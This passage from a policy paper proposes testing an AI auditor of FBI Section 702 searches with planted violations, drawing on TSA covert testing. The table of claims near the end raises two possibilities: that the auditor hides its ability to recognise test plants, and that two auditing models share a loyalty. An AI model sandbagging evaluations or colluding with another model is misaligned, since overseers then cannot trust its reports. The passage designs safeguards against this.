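The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has long tested its own checkpoints this way. GAO's *Transportation Security* described in 2008 how undercover inspectors try to carry threat objects through checkpoints or hide them in checked bags. GAO has also run its own tests for Congress. *Undercover GAO Investigation Exposes Vulnerabilities in Airport Security* reports that GAO investigators got through checkpoints with liquids and other materials that could be combined to make a bomb.

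These tests have repeatedly exposed serious failures that ordinary inspections could have missed. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, found very high failure rates. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the department's inspector general, John Roth, told a House subcommittee that TSA's own tests had already shown similar results. An agency can test itself honestly and still leave the problems it finds unsolved if nobody outside sees the results.

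TSA set up a process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses its tests revealed. By September 2018, its inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses and TSA had formally resolved none of them, according to House Oversight Democrats (2019). TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on a problem. GAO (2019) observed tests at five airports and found that TSA had improved at running them but could still choose better what to test.

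Who ran the tests mattered too. TSA's headquarters inspectors ran some, and officials at the airports ran others. GAO found that TSA could not ensure the quality of the airport officials' results, according to HSToday, a security news site. This is a reason to keep FBI field offices, and anyone else judged by the score, away from the planted violations.

Secrecy has since made the response even worse. In 2025 the department's inspector general ran new undercover tests and questioned whether TSA's scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers could now keep on. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The 13 included three members of Congress but none of TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem.

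The inspector general issued the report on 1 November 2025. The department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but by March 2026 it had not replied. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, had told lawmakers under oath that it had carried out all the recommendations. The inspector general said he had received no evidence of this.

Results from an AI auditor's tests could disappear in the same way. The law should require that the scores go directly to the committee and set a date for publishing at least the number of plants and the number missed, which would reveal nothing about a real search. The vendor and the FBI's compliance staff need to know what kinds of violation the auditor missed, so they can improve it or add other checks. They should not get the plants themselves, because a vendor could train the next version to recognise them. If the vendor needs examples,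 the committee can release a few and never use them in another test.

A bad score should also have an automatic consequence. If the auditor missed more planted violations than the plan allowed, the committee could treat every "compliant" verdict from that run as "cannot tell" until a better auditor repeated the work. The committee would then not have to argue about whether the failure was serious.

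### What each test supports

The table lists claims a committee might make about the FBI's searches if the tests went well. The percentages are lower limits at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Test that supports it | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor catches at least 95% of logged violations | It reports 59 out of 59 plants | The plants resemble real violations, and the auditor cannot tell them apart |
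| It catches at least 95% of a particular type | It reports 59 out of 59 plants of that type | The same, and nobody has overlooked another type |
| 106 logged searches broke the rules | Cleared reviewers read all 252 flagged files | The files are genuine, and the reviewers apply the law correctly |
| At most about 70 violations remain among the searches it passed | Reviewers read a random 300 and find none | The draw was random, the files are genuine, and the reviewers miss nothing |
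| The result does not depend on one company's model | A second model judges every record, and reviewers settle the disagreements | The two models do not share a blind spot or a loyalty |
| The auditor cannot easily recognise plants | The auditor, other models and experienced analysts all fail to pick them out | The auditor is not hiding its ability to do so |
| The FBI's software logs every search | Undercover testers find all their own searches in the log | The testers tried every route, and no second copy of the data exists |
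| The FBI obeyed Section 702 | No single test; all of the above support it in part | All of the above, and the audit plan interprets the law correctly |
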